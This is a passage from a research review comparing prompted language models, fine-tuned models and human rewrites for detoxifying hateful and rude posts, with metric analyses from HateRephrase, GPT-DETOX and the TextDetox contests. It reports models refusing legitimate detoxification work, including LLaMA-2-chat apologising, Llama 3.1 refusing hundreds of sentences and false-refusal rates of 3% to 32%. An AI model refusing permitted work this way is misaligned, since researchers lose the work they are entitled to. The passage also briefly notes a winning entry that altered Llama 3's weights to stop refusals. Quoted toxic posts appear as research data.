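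| System | Hate reduction (higher is better) | Relevance (higher is better) | Hallucination (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human rewrites | 3.50 | 4.30 | 1.33 |
| BART trained on ParaDetox | 2.50 | 3.30 | 1.43 |
| LLaMA-2-chat, three examples | 1.46 | 2.90 | 1.83 |
| GPT-3.5, three examples | 4.47 | 4.60 | 1.32 |

GPT-3.5 scored almost a full point higher than the human rewrites on hate reduction. This is not very surprising, because the human writers were only trying to make the posts less hateful, while GPT-3.5 was prompted to remove the hatred if it could. A rewrite like "Ask them to leave the nation" meets Masud and colleagues' goal but still deserves a middling rating for hate reduction.

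The lead in relevance is less certain because the gap of 0.30 may be only slightly larger than its standard error. With 30 outputs per system, that error would be about 0.26 if ratings typically varied by about one point between outputs.

The annotators rated only outputs from the prompt with three examples, so the finding that GPT-3.5 outperformed people doesn't cover the zero-shot prompt with which it got its best hybrid score.

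### Why LLaMA-2-chat scored so well and so badly

LLaMA-2-chat with examples scored best of all the systems on the automatic measures of hate reduction, with an HIR of 0.53 and 94% of its outputs classified as non-toxic. But the annotators gave it the lowest rating for hate reduction, 1.46 out of 5. Its similarity score of 0.11 suggests that most of its outputs had little to do with the original posts.

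Refusals could produce this pattern, because an apology is fluent, polite and unlike the human rewrite, and an annotator could reasonably decide that it doesn't reduce the hatred in a post. Agarwal and colleagues don't mention refusals, but they write that the model changed the meaning of posts and sometimes added information.

The best support for the refusal explanation comes from *DetoxLLM* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024), which tested the same 7-billion-weight model on toxic texts from a range of websites. The model frequently apologised and declined because of inappropriate language. The researchers judged 98% of its outputs non-toxic and 99% fluent, but similarity to the source was only 0.20, compared with 0.57 on the ParaDetox test set, where much of the problem is swearing. Worked examples might make refusals more likely, because the prompt then contains three extra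 attacks on Muslims before the post.

Other evidence fits less well. LLaMA-1 had no chat training that would have taught it to refuse, and its similarity also fell by more than half when the prompt contained examples. It may have gone off topic, for instance by continuing the list of examples, and LLaMA-2-chat may sometimes have done the same. Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?*, tested LLaMA-2-chat on 500 toxic English sentences and found that examples lowered its similarity only from 0.70 to 0.63. (Its successor, Llama-3-8B-instruct, simply refused, so they have no detoxification scores for it.)

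The few LLaMA-2-chat outputs that Agarwal and colleagues print aren't refusals either. One keeps the phrase "islamic menace" and changes the rest of the sentence. Another, from the prompt with reasoning, describes Islam as "nothing but a death cult", which is arguably worse than the original. Outputs like these would explain the low human ratings but not the 94% style accuracy. The full set was most likely a mixture of refusals, off-topic text and bad rewrites, in unknown proportions. A separate count of refusals would have helped, and they are common enough to matter. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, measured rates from 3% to 32% across nine models, including GPT-3.5.

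### A post against Islam becomes a plea for tolerance

Agarwal and colleagues print GPT-3.5's responses to all four prompts for one post, which makes three claims about Islam. The table gives paraphrases of the post and two of the responses, one to the plain instruction and one to the prompt with three examples.

| Original post | Instruction only | Three examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Islam is more like a cult than a religion. | Islam may look different from traditional religions, but millions of people follow it. | Some people see Islam as a cult. |
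| Its beliefs cause people to rape children and commit violence. | Some Muslims have done such things, but they don't represent the religion. | Some individuals misinterpret its beliefs and do harm. |
| Our country should not accept it. | We should aim for understanding and acceptance. | There are concerns about accepting it here. |

The post's writer wants the country to reject Islam, but the zero-shot version argues for accepting it, so it reads like a reply to the post. The prompt that added a definition of hate speech had GPT-3.5's highest hybrid score, but its version also ends by calling for tolerance and acceptance of all religions.

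The version with examples weakens the writer's opposition and also changes the meaning. It reports that some people think Islam is like a cult, which the writer asserts directly, and it blames people who misinterpret the religion's beliefs rather than the beliefs themselves. GPT-3.5 may have picked up the idea of misinterpretation from one of the three worked examples, where it also appears. The prompt with reasoning gave a similar result, ending with a suggestion to "carefully evaluate" whether to accept Islam.

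GPT-3.5 stayed closer to the same post in a separate demonstration, where the researchers asked it to say whether the post was hateful, identify the hateful parts and rephrase them. In the rephrased version, Islam looks more like a "group" than a religion, people can misinterpret its beliefs to commit crimes, and the country should scrutinise it. This keeps all three sentences and their general direction, though calling a religion a "group" is barely a criticism.

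One post can't show how often the zero-shot prompts reversed a writer's position. The average similarity scores don't help, because they are almost the same for the zero-shot prompts and the prompt with examples. These scores come from the kind of model that is good at matching topics, but *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza* (Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2024) reports that such models struggle to separate opposing views on the same topic. The human ratings of relevance might have missed a reversal too, since a defence of Islam is relevant to an attack on it. Masud and colleagues used a stricter rule when they evaluated their own system. A rewrite that reversed the writer's position got the lowest score for adequacy, their measure of preserved meaning, even if it was fluent.

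The hybrid score can be higher for a rewrite that reverses the writer's meaning than for a faithful one. One post says that all religions bring death but Islam is the worst. With the reasoning prompt, GPT-3.5 changed this to say that all religions have negative consequences and Islam is among the most problematic. This is close to what the writer meant, in calmer words, but Agarwal and colleagues list it as a failure because its toxicity fell by less than 0.2. If Perspective had rated the original as highly toxic, a plea for tolerance would have passed the cut-off easily, despite reversing the writer's meaning.

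Newer models have shown the same tendency, but more mildly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*, asked 17 models to make rude Chinese comments acceptable while keeping their emotional tone. Depending on the model, a classifier judged 5% to 22% of the rewrites to be polite where the writer had been angry or sarcastic (15% for GPT-4o). Wang and colleagues had removed hate speech from their data because they considered it unsuitable for rewriting.

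## Rewriting with and without examples (GPT-DETOX, 2024)

Worked examples barely changed GPT-3.5's scores in HateRephrase. Pesaranghader and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo up to ten examples at a time, on sentences that were mostly easier to clean up than those in HateRephrase, and the examples clearly raised the joint score. The whole gain came from similarity (SIM), which is meant to measure how much of the meaning is preserved. There are good reasons to think that much of the gain reflects lighter editing instead.

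### The prompts and the choice of examples

The zero-shot prompt tells the model to replace only the offensive words "while using the remaining words". The few-shot prompt tells it to replace offensive words with respectful ones and follow the examples, but doesn't mention keeping the remaining words, so the prompts differ in more than the examples. If this difference in wording had any effect, it should have led the model to change less of the text with the zero-shot prompt.

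Pesaranghader and colleagues tried 1, 3, 5, 8 and 10 examples, each a toxic sentence and its rewrite from the training part of the dataset. They chose the examples in three ways. The first was at random. In the second, word matching, they chose pairs whose toxic sentence shared an offensive word with the new sentence, so a sentence containing "stupid" came with examples of how people rewrote "stupid". In the third, context matching, they chose the training sentences whose vectors had the highest cosine similarity to the new sentence's vector. These can be about the same subject as the new sentence without sharing an offensive word.

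For each method, GPT-DETOX reports only the results for the number of examples that worked best. It doesn't report choosing this number on sentences separate from the test sentences, so the few-shot scores may have a slight advantage.

Som, Sikka and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrations Are All You Need*, ran similar experiments on the same two datasets with several OpenAI models and Vicuna. Examples similar to the new sentence usually worked better than random ones, and most of the benefit came from the first ten (the first four for Vicuna). Keeping only a tenth of the training pairs reduced performance only slightly, so the method doesn't need a huge collection of human rewrites. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) describes a method that needs only one example per prompt. It sorts the toxic texts in each language into three clusters. The model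 estimates the features of a new text to find its cluster, then receives a representative example and an explanation of how to rewrite that kind of text.

### Reddit comments rewritten by sociolinguists

Pesaranghader and colleagues tested their prompts on the 671 ParaDetox test sentences and on the test part of APPDIA, about 200 Reddit comments. Atwell, Hassan and Alikhani (2022) built APPDIA from comments that a classifier had flagged as offensive and moderators later removed. Three sociolinguists worked through 5,800 comments and produced 1,981 rewrites, about two thirds of them for comments from political forums.

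The sociolinguists replaced or deleted a few words where that was enough, and otherwise rephrased the whole comment. They discarded any comment they couldn't make inoffensive without changing its intent, so APPDIA, like ParaDetox, leaves out the hardest cases. Forums on men's rights and dating strategy supplied only 37 rewrites, partly because they had little traffic and partly because many of their removed comments were too toxic to rewrite.

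Even so, some of the published rewrites change the intent. One comment calls on protesters to drag Florida's governor out of his home and put him on public trial. The rewrite says that they "should go for a public trial", which drops the violence. Another comment asks what "backward" country someone lives in, and the rewrite asks only what country they live in.

Atwell and colleagues argue that the rewrites preserve meaning because they share many words with the originals (a BLEU score of 60). This is weak evidence, since the version without "backward" shares nearly all its words with the original but loses the point of the question, which was to insult the country.

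### The scores

The table compares the prompts with the human rewrites and with the best fine-tuned model for each dataset. Among the models Pesaranghader and colleagues list, BART has the highest joint score (J) on ParaDetox and T5 has the highest on APPDIA. STA is style accuracy and FL is fluency.

| Method | ParaDetox STA | SIM | FL | J | APPDIA STA | SIM | FL | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
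| Human rewrites | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Zero-shot prompt | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Random examples | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Word-matched examples | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Context-matched examples | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

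On both datasets, the zero-shot prompt removed toxicity most reliably, but its rewrites were the least similar to the source. Random examples accounted for 0.05 of the 0.07 improvement in J on ParaDetox and 0.08 of the 0.09 on APPDIA. Most of the benefit apparently comes from showing the model how lightly people edit, whatever the examples are about.

Not every model reaches the zero-shot score of 0.70. *Text Detoxification* tested Meta's Llama 3.1 (the version with 8 billion weights) on the same 671 sentences, and it scored a J of only 0.30 with a zero-shot prompt and 0.37 with five examples. It refused to rewrite 278 sentences without examples and 213 with them. On the sentences it did rewrite, J was about 0.51 without examples and 0.55 with them, so roughly two thirds of the overall improvement came from fewer refusals. Qwen2.5, a model of similar size from Alibaba, scored 0.64 with five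 examples.

### Free paraphrase and light edits

GPT-3.5 Turbo's zero-shot rewrites tended to be long, polite paraphrases of the whole sentence, even though the prompt told it to keep the remaining words. With examples, it changed less and left more toxicity in. One ParaDetox sentence warns the reader never to change the writer's edits, "or i will come to your house, and i will cut you". These are the four rewrites that Pesaranghader and colleagues print, partly paraphrased:

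| Prompt | Rewrite | J |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | Asks the reader to "please refrain" from changing the edits and mentions a possible "negative consequence" | 0.50 |
| Random examples | Keeps the threat to come to the house, but with "harm" instead of "cut" | 0.00 |
| Word-matched examples | Keeps the threat to come to the house, but with "confront" instead of "cut" | 0.95 |
| Context-matched examples | Says not to change the edits "or there will be consequences" | 0.69 |

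The highest-scoring version still contains a threat to turn up at someone's home. It changes little except one verb, which is enough to pass the toxicity classifier and keeps its similarity to the original very high.

On both datasets, Som and colleagues found that an instruction alone gave the least toxic text but the lowest overlap with the human rewrites, and that examples without an instruction left the most toxicity.

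They also ran a test that helps to explain what the examples do. They collected rude lines from film and television subtitles and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write the reference rewrites. When they tested the same model on this dataset, its outputs matched the references better with no examples than with forty. This makes sense if examples mainly teach a model to edit the way the reference writers did, because here the model had written the references itself. (Som and colleagues favour a similar explanation, but add that their instruction may have worked badly with examples.)

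A prompt can produce lighter edits without examples. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*, compared a bare instruction to detoxify a sentence with one that listed the toxic words to remove and asked the model to keep the meaning and style. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, the longer instruction raised average similarity across 15 languages from 0.74 to 0.85, but lowered the non-toxicity score from 0.82 to 0.74. Pesaranghader and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they used examples. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo improved on both scores, probably because it did so badly with the bare instruction.

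### Does higher similarity mean that more meaning survives?

On ParaDetox, the zero-shot prompt's SIM score is within 0.03 of the human rewrites' score, and the prompt with context-matched examples scores 0.10 above the human rewrites. GPT-3.5 Turbo probably scored higher because it kept more of the original words, not because it preserved meaning better than the people whose rewrites it was imitating. Fluency scores also distort the comparison, since the classifier rejected 12% of the human rewrites as bad English but only 1% of the zero-shot outputs.

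Human preferences also cast doubt on SIM. Pesaranghader and colleagues showed three annotators each toxic sentence with two unlabeled rewrites, one from the prompt with ten context-matched examples and one from the fine-tuned model. The annotators preferred the prompted version at least 76% of the time on every criterion, with moderate to substantial agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.45 to 0.76).

On APPDIA, the annotators chose the prompted version for content preservation 80% of the time, although the fine-tuned T5 had a higher SIM score (0.88 against 0.81). On ParaDetox, they chose the prompted version 81% of the time, although the SIM scores were almost equal. This may be because they had to pick the best *non-toxic* paraphrase and so marked down rewrites that stayed offensive, even when judging content. Atwell and colleagues had noticed that T5 often stayed too close to the original, and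 in their tests only 51% of its outputs passed the classifier.

Som and colleagues also found that human ratings didn't follow word overlap, which BLEU measures. A single annotator gave each rewrite one score from 1 to 5 for both meaning and inoffensiveness. On ParaDetox, Vicuna with ten examples had an average rating of 4.53 and a BLEU score of 53, while OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with forty examples had an average rating of 4.22 and a BLEU score of 70.

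The preference for few-shot rewrites over those of older, fine-tuned models is fairly convincing. But neither study had people rate the zero-shot outputs, so nobody judged whether examples helped GPT-3.5 Turbo preserve meaning.

The printed rewrites give mixed evidence on whether examples help. For a sentence about "brainless, hypocritical marxist pigs", the zero-shot version describes people who lack critical thinking and hold contradictory views influenced by Marxism, which is wordy but keeps most of the criticism. The version with random examples loses almost all of it, referring only to people "with differing political beliefs". In another case, the zero-shot prompt did worse. It turned a crude remark that "west" is spoiled into a description of a privileged person who may act entitled, though the writer apparently meant the West. With context-matched examples, the model wrote "The west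 is spoiled."

The J score can also depend on how the toxicity classifier responds to a small difference in wording. One Reddit comment refuses to give certain people "the respect of being called women" and then abuses them. All four rewrites keep the refusal. The zero-shot version calls the people's perspectives "misguided and troubled" and gets a J of 0.74, while the few-shot versions call the people "deluded and misguided individuals" and get zero. El Attar and colleagues also found harmless rewrites with very low scores. GPT-4.1 mini's "dmvs are unbelievable." differs from the human version only by a full stop, but its J was 0.0006.

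### Choosing the best of sixteen

Pesaranghader and colleagues got their highest scores from an ensemble, which runs all the prompts on each sentence and keeps one output. One of the sixteen outputs comes from the zero-shot prompt, and the other fifteen come from combining three ways of choosing examples with five different numbers of examples. When they kept the output with the highest J, the average J was 0.89 on ParaDetox and 0.87 on APPDIA. When they selected by the average of STA and SIM instead, the average J was 0.86 on ParaDetox and 0.82 on APPDIA.

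The selection needs no human rewrite, so a website could use it on new comments. It may well produce better text than a single prompt. But J can't show how much better, because J also chose the outputs. If $J_{i,p}$ is the score of prompt $p$ on sentence $i$, then:

$$J_{\text{ensemble}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{p} J_{i,p} \;\ge\; \max_{p}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_{i,p}$$

The right-hand side is the score of the best single prompt. The ensemble can't score lower on the same outputs, whatever their actual quality.

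If all sixteen rewrites of a sentence deserved a score of 0.75, but the metric made random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest of sixteen independent scores would average about 0.93. The ensemble would appear to gain 0.18 without producing better rewrites. The real inflation is probably smaller, because rewrites of the same sentence by the same model tend to share the same errors. But errors in a metric aren't always random. Of the four printed rewrites of the threat about the edits, this rule would select the one that threatens to come to the house and "confront" the reader.

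Machine translation researchers have studied this problem in more detail. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call it metric interference. In one experiment, they generated 20 candidate translations of each sentence and chose among them with the help of COMET, an automatic metric. For English to Chinese, this raised the average COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4, while BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. They also found that selection weakened the link between COMET and human scores.

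Judging the chosen outputs with a different metric doesn't fully solve the problem, because similar metrics often share biases. This matters for the trained rewriter in *Text Detoxification*, which was rewarded for similarity and non-toxicity. The paper reports that it preserved meaning better than human rewrites, with a SIM of 0.82 to 0.84 against 0.77. Training and testing used different similarity models, but both were sentence-embedding models, so the result may partly reflect a shared preference for unchanged wording.

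A fair test of the ensemble would fix the selection rule in advance, then have people compare its choices with the outputs of the best single prompt and the zero-shot prompt. The raters shouldn't know which method produced each output, and they should judge meaning separately from offensiveness. The test would also need a control that uses the same rule to select among sixteen outputs from the zero-shot prompt alone. Pesaranghader and colleagues conclude that multiple prompts are necessary to capture different aspects of detoxification, but without this control, the benefit could come simply from having sixteen attempts.

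### A hostile wish becomes a kind one

One Reddit comment in APPDIA reads "i wish i could spit my unvaccinated saliva on you and your family." All four GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrites printed in GPT-DETOX reverse its meaning. In the zero-shot rewrite, the speaker hopes the saliva does not touch the reader or their loved ones. With random or word-matched examples, the model wrote "I wish you and your family well." With context-matched examples, the speaker wishes that the family could be safe from the saliva.

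In the HateRephrase post about Islam, only the zero-shot prompts reversed the writer's position, and the examples seemed to prevent this, but here they didn't help. The sociolinguist's version, "i wish i could weaponize my unvaccinated saliva", is less personal but still hostile, so it is doubtful that anyone would want a website to publish it.

Pesaranghader and colleagues acknowledge that these outputs negate the writer's intention. Their ensemble can't correct the problem when the classifier still labels a faithful rewrite as toxic. That rewrite gets a J of zero, while a fluent, friendly reversal scores above zero if it has any similarity to the original, so the ensemble selects the reversal.

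## Prompted models in the TextDetox contests, 2024 and 2025

Pesaranghader and colleagues tested one model on English text. The TextDetox contests allow a broader comparison, because many teams rewrote the same sentences in up to fifteen languages and the organisers scored every entry in the same way. Zero-shot prompts were rarely the best method. They removed toxicity well, but their rewrites were further from the original than those from trained models or prompts with examples. It is less clear how much this should count against them, because the rankings change with the language and the grader.

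### The contests and their baselines

*Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes the first contest, which covered English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic. For each language, the organisers collected 1,000 toxic sentences with human rewrites. They gave the teams 400 of these pairs and asked them to rewrite the other 600 sentences. Thousands of older pairs were also available in English and Russian.

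The 2025 contest added Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English written in Latin letters). Each new language also had 600 test sentences but no training pairs. Both contests mainly covered swearing and open insults.

Dementieva and colleagues ran several baselines in 2025. The simplest copies the input. Another deletes every word on a list of toxic terms, and a third translates the sentence into English, rewrites it with the BART model trained on ParaDetox and translates it back. The strongest is mT0, a multilingual model that one of the leading teams of 2024 had fine-tuned on human rewrites in the original nine languages.

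They also gave one basic zero-shot instruction to three OpenAI models: GPT-4 in its June 2023 version, GPT-4o, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January 2025. (The overview labels o3-mini as GPT-3.5 in one place, apparently by mistake.)

### How people rated the rewrites in 2024

Crowd workers decided the final ranking in 2024. They rated 17 entries on 100 sentences per language, judging whether the source or the rewrite was more toxic, whether the two had a similar meaning, and how fluent each was. A rewrite got full marks for fluency if it was at least as fluent as its source, which is an easy standard to meet when the source is a social media post. The organisers multiplied the three scores.

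The winning entry scored 0.774, against 0.851 for the human rewrites. It gave ten examples to a version of Meta's Llama 3 whose weights had been altered to stop it from refusing, so it was not a prompt-only method. The best entry that left the weights unchanged came fifth, with 0.708. *RAG Meets Detox* (Řehulka and Šuppa, 2024) describes this system, which gave Llama 3 examples similar to each new sentence. Another team's zero-shot prompt to Llama 3 scored 0.564, and deleting the words on the list scored 0.560.

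The table averages the human ratings over eight languages. It leaves out Amharic because, for that language, the winner used a trained model and Řehulka and Šuppa only deleted words that were on a list.

| System | Less toxic than source | Same meaning | Fluency | Joint score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human rewrites | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 with ten examples and altered weights | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
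| Fine-tuned mT0 (second place) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 with similar examples and a word list | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3, zero-shot | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Deleting listed words | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

The zero-shot prompt reduced toxicity about as well as the fine-tuned model, but raters thought it kept the meaning in only about two thirds of cases. Deletion got a similar joint score. It usually kept the meaning but left many sentences as toxic as before.

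The examples may not account for all of the difference between the Llama 3 entries, since each team wrote its own instructions. Refusals could also have lowered the zero-shot entry's score for preserving meaning, but the contest overview doesn't report how often the model refused.

Prompting did much better in English, where six of the seven best entries used it. Moonshot AI's chatbot Kimi, prompted with examples, got the highest score, 0.907. The human rewrites scored 0.885, but with only 100 sentences, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Zero-shot Llama 3 scored 0.737.

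The same Kimi entry's automatic score in English was 0.408, below the 0.447 for deletion. In 2024 this score was the product of non-toxicity, similarity to the source and ChrF, which counts the letter sequences an output shares with the human rewrite. A good rewrite in different words therefore lost points. Dementieva and colleagues add that the automatic leaderboard was public during the contest and some teams tuned their systems to it.

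### How the 2025 score works

The 2025 score dropped ChrF. For a source $s$, an output $g$ and a human rewrite $r$, its similarity part is the weighted sum mentioned earlier:

$$\text{SIM} = w\,\cos\big(e(s), e(g)\big) + (1-w)\,\cos\big(e(g), e(r)\big)$$

Dementieva and colleagues don't state the weight $w$, but their results imply that it is 0.4. In 2024, the average similarity between the English sources and their human rewrites was 0.82. A copy of the source has a similarity of 1 to the source and 0.82 to the human rewrite, and for the human rewrite these two figures swap places:

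$$\text{copy: } 0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.82 = 0.892 \qquad \text{human rewrite: } 0.4 \times 0.82 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.928$$

These are exactly the scores in the 2025 results. Resemblance to the human rewrite therefore counts more than resemblance to the source. This probably helps models like mT0, which was trained on rewrites people wrote under similar instructions.

It also inflates the score of the human rewrites, because the formula compares each one with itself. The human rewrites automatically get full marks for non-toxicity, since an output only has to match the human rewrite to earn them. This makes their average of 0.854 a very demanding target for any system.

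At the other end of the scale, copying every input scores 0.475, so a system that scores 0.5 has achieved almost nothing. A fairer measure is the share of the distance from copying to the human rewrites that a system covers. For GPT-4 on the nine original languages, this is:

$$\frac{0.637 - 0.475}{0.854 - 0.475} \approx 0.43$$

### Zero-shot GPT-4 against a trained model

The table gives the automatic scores for the nine languages with training data and the six without. The organisers' tables don't include the GPT-4o figures, but *MetaDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Hosseinbeigi, Kelishami and colleagues, 2025) reports them.

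| System | Nine languages | Distance covered | Six languages | Distance covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying the input | 0.475 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.560 | 22% | 0.535 | 15% |
| o3-mini, zero-shot | 0.562 | 23% | 0.484 | 1% |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.637 | 43% | 0.579 | 27% |
| mT0, fine-tuned | 0.675 | 53% | 0.572 | 25% |
| GemDetox, fine-tuned (first place) | 0.685 | 55% | 0.643 | 44% |
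| Human rewrites | 0.854 | 100% | 0.847 | 100% |

GPT-4 was the oldest of the three OpenAI models but did best. In English, o3-mini removed toxicity about as well as GPT-4 (0.981 against 0.982), but its similarity score was lower (0.768 against 0.802). o3-mini may have paraphrased more freely, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with a zero-shot prompt in GPT-DETOX.

On the original nine languages, GPT-4 beat mT0 only in Spanish. On the other six, GPT-4's average was slightly higher, but it won only in French, Japanese and Hebrew. mT0 did better in Italian and Hinglish and much better in Tatar (0.580 against 0.468), although it had no training pairs in Hinglish or Tatar. The organisers mention only Italian as an exception to GPT-4's lead.

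GPT-4's result in Hebrew (0.513 against 0.415) may be partly due to how the organisers produced the reference rewrites. A language model drafted them and people corrected the drafts, so another language model might come closer to the wording of the references.

In Amharic, Tatar and Hinglish, GPT-4 scored lower than copying the toxic originals unchanged. This suggests that a basic instruction was of little use in these languages. GPT-4's rewrites were not necessarily worse than the originals, though, because copies score so well on similarity.

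### A different grader changes the English ranking

In the 2025 contest, the organisers used an LLM judge instead of human raters to grade 100 sentences per language. The judge was a version of Llama 3.1 that they had fine-tuned on human ratings from earlier contests to bring its grades closer to people's. It assessed toxicity and whether the meaning was the same, while the automatic system still scored fluency.

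For English, the judge almost reversed the order:

| System | Similarity, automatic | Similarity, LLM judge | Joint score, automatic | Joint score, LLM judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human rewrites | 0.928 | 0.960 | 0.822 | 0.846 |
| mT0, fine-tuned | 0.872 | 0.965 | 0.727 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.802 | 0.963 | 0.708 | 0.858 |
| o3-mini, zero-shot | 0.768 | 0.995 | 0.688 | 0.893 |
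| Copying the input | 0.892 | 1.000 | 0.353 | 0.370 |

o3-mini's rewrites scored lowest on the automatic measure of similarity to the source and the human version, but the judge rated nearly all of them as meaning the same as the source. Both results could be right, since a sentence can keep its meaning while most of its words change. The judge may also have overrated how well fluent paraphrases kept the meaning.

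The judge's English scores are close together, though. o3-mini and the human rewrites differ in similarity by only three or four sentences out of 100. GPT-4 and mT0 have nearly the same similarity score, and GPT-4 is ahead only because the judge rated its outputs slightly less toxic.

GPT-4 beat mT0 in four of the fifteen languages by the automatic score and in seven by the judge's. The judge's average score was higher for mT0 over the original nine languages (0.768 against 0.715) and for GPT-4 over the six new ones (0.662 against 0.641). The judge also gave zero-shot prompting much lower scores in some languages than in English, such as 0.293 for the similarity of o3-mini's output in Tatar. Its scores for the six new languages are less trustworthy, because its training ratings covered none of them.

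Dementieva and colleagues conclude from the automatic scores that good detoxification requires either fine-tuning or advanced prompting, and that "prompting alone appears insufficient". This is reasonable for a basic zero-shot instruction used across many languages. Both graders ranked mT0 above all the zero-shot systems on the nine languages with training data, and the human ratings of Llama 3 in 2024 also support the conclusion.

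The conclusion is much weaker for English, where the two graders disagree and the automatic one gives higher scores to systems that imitate the reference rewrites. The contest also included only one zero-shot instruction, and a better one might have reduced the loss of similarity. The conclusion doesn't extend to every kind of prompting, because an entry without any fine-tuning finished second.

### Entries that used prompts without training

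Several teams in 2025 added examples or reasoning steps to their prompts, and some generated multiple rewrites and picked one. The table compares five of these entries with two of the baselines.

| Model and method | Automatic, nine languages | Automatic, six languages | LLM judge, nine languages | LLM judge, six languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaDetox: DeepSeek with examples, reasoning and selection | 0.685 | 0.609 | 0.812 | 0.691 |
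| Jiaozipi: DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi with examples and selection | 0.656 | 0.607 | 0.768 | 0.688 |
| HF_Detox: GPT-4o mini with steps and examples | 0.636 | 0.578 | 0.768 | 0.718 |
| Team Detox: GPT-4o mini with examples and masked toxic words | 0.611 | 0.595 | 0.722 | 0.704 |
| d1n910: DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning | 0.604 | 0.575 | 0.742 | 0.674 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.637 | 0.579 | 0.715 | 0.662 |
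| mT0, fine-tuned | 0.675 | 0.572 | 0.768 | 0.641 |

By the automatic score, only the two entries that selected among several rewrites beat zero-shot GPT-4 on the nine languages. By the judge's scores, the other three all beat GPT-4 on both sets of languages. Because the entries used different models, the table can't show how much any one technique contributed.

MetaDetox prompted DeepSeek, a model from the Chinese company of the same name, to find the toxic parts of a sentence, explain why they were toxic, and then write mild, neutral and formal versions. For the original nine languages, the prompt included 8 to 12 examples from the training data. For the other six, it included 12 to 16 examples that ChatGPT had written.

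The model produced 15 rewrites of each sentence, five in each style. The team picked the best rewrite in each style with a similarity model and a toxicity classifier, both of which the contest also used for scoring. They then submitted all three rewrites to the contest's evaluation system and, for each sentence, kept the one with the highest official score.

That last step depended on human rewrites of the test sentences, because the official score compares each output with a human rewrite. A website couldn't use the same procedure on new comments, which would have no such rewrites. The step also inflates the result, as it did for the GPT-DETOX ensemble.

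Hosseinbeigi and colleagues tested what they call reranking on 100 English sentences. The joint score was 0.681 without it and 0.742 with it. Zero-shot GPT-4 scored 0.708 on the full English test set, so the examples and reasoning steps alone apparently did no better than a basic instruction to a different model. The comparison is rough, partly because the team may have compared a result for 100 sentences with one for 600, as 0.742 is also MetaDetox's official score on all 600 English sentences.

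The team tried five random sets of examples for each language and kept the best. Depending on the set, the joint score varied by up to 0.05 in either direction, about as much as the gain from reranking.

MetaDetox also scored highly with the LLM judge, which played no part in the selection. It averaged 0.812 on the nine languages, close to the 0.822 for the human rewrites, so its lead isn't purely a product of the selection rule. In English, however, MetaDetox and zero-shot o3-mini both scored 0.893. By that measure, the extra work brought no benefit in English, though it may have helped a lot in Arabic, where MetaDetox scored 0.826 and o3-mini 0.595.

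Farid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *HF_Detox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, used a much simpler method with GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. They prompted it to find the toxic words, think of a neutral synonym for each, replace them, and check that nothing else had changed. According to the organisers, the prompt also included three examples in the same language as the sentence being rewritten. The paper doesn't mention selecting among several outputs, so the results seem to come from the prompt and the model alone.

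This entry's automatic score was almost identical to zero-shot GPT-4's, and its score from the judge was clearly higher. The judge rated it level with mT0 on the nine languages and well ahead on the other six. The team also tried a one-sentence zero-shot prompt but don't report its score, so it is impossible to tell whether the steps or the examples helped. They used prompting partly because OpenAI's policy on harmful content prevented them from fine-tuning a model on toxic sentences.

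Reasoning does not guarantee a better score. The d1n910 entry used DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, with a prompt that asked for reasoning, and its automatic score was lower than zero-shot GPT-4's on both sets of languages. Choosing among several outputs doesn't always help either. Another entry had Llama 3.1 reason about each sentence, then chose among five outputs by overlap in wording, and scored only 0.549 on the nine languages. Selection may raise a contest score mainly when the selection rule resembles the scoring rule.

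### One Llama 3 prompt, improved step by step

The clearest evidence about what a prompt can do comes from the 2024 contest, because Řehulka and Šuppa tested their Llama 3 prompt in stages. They started with a zero-shot instruction to rewrite only the toxic parts and keep the other words. The model still rewrote some sentences entirely, which made those outputs very different from the input.

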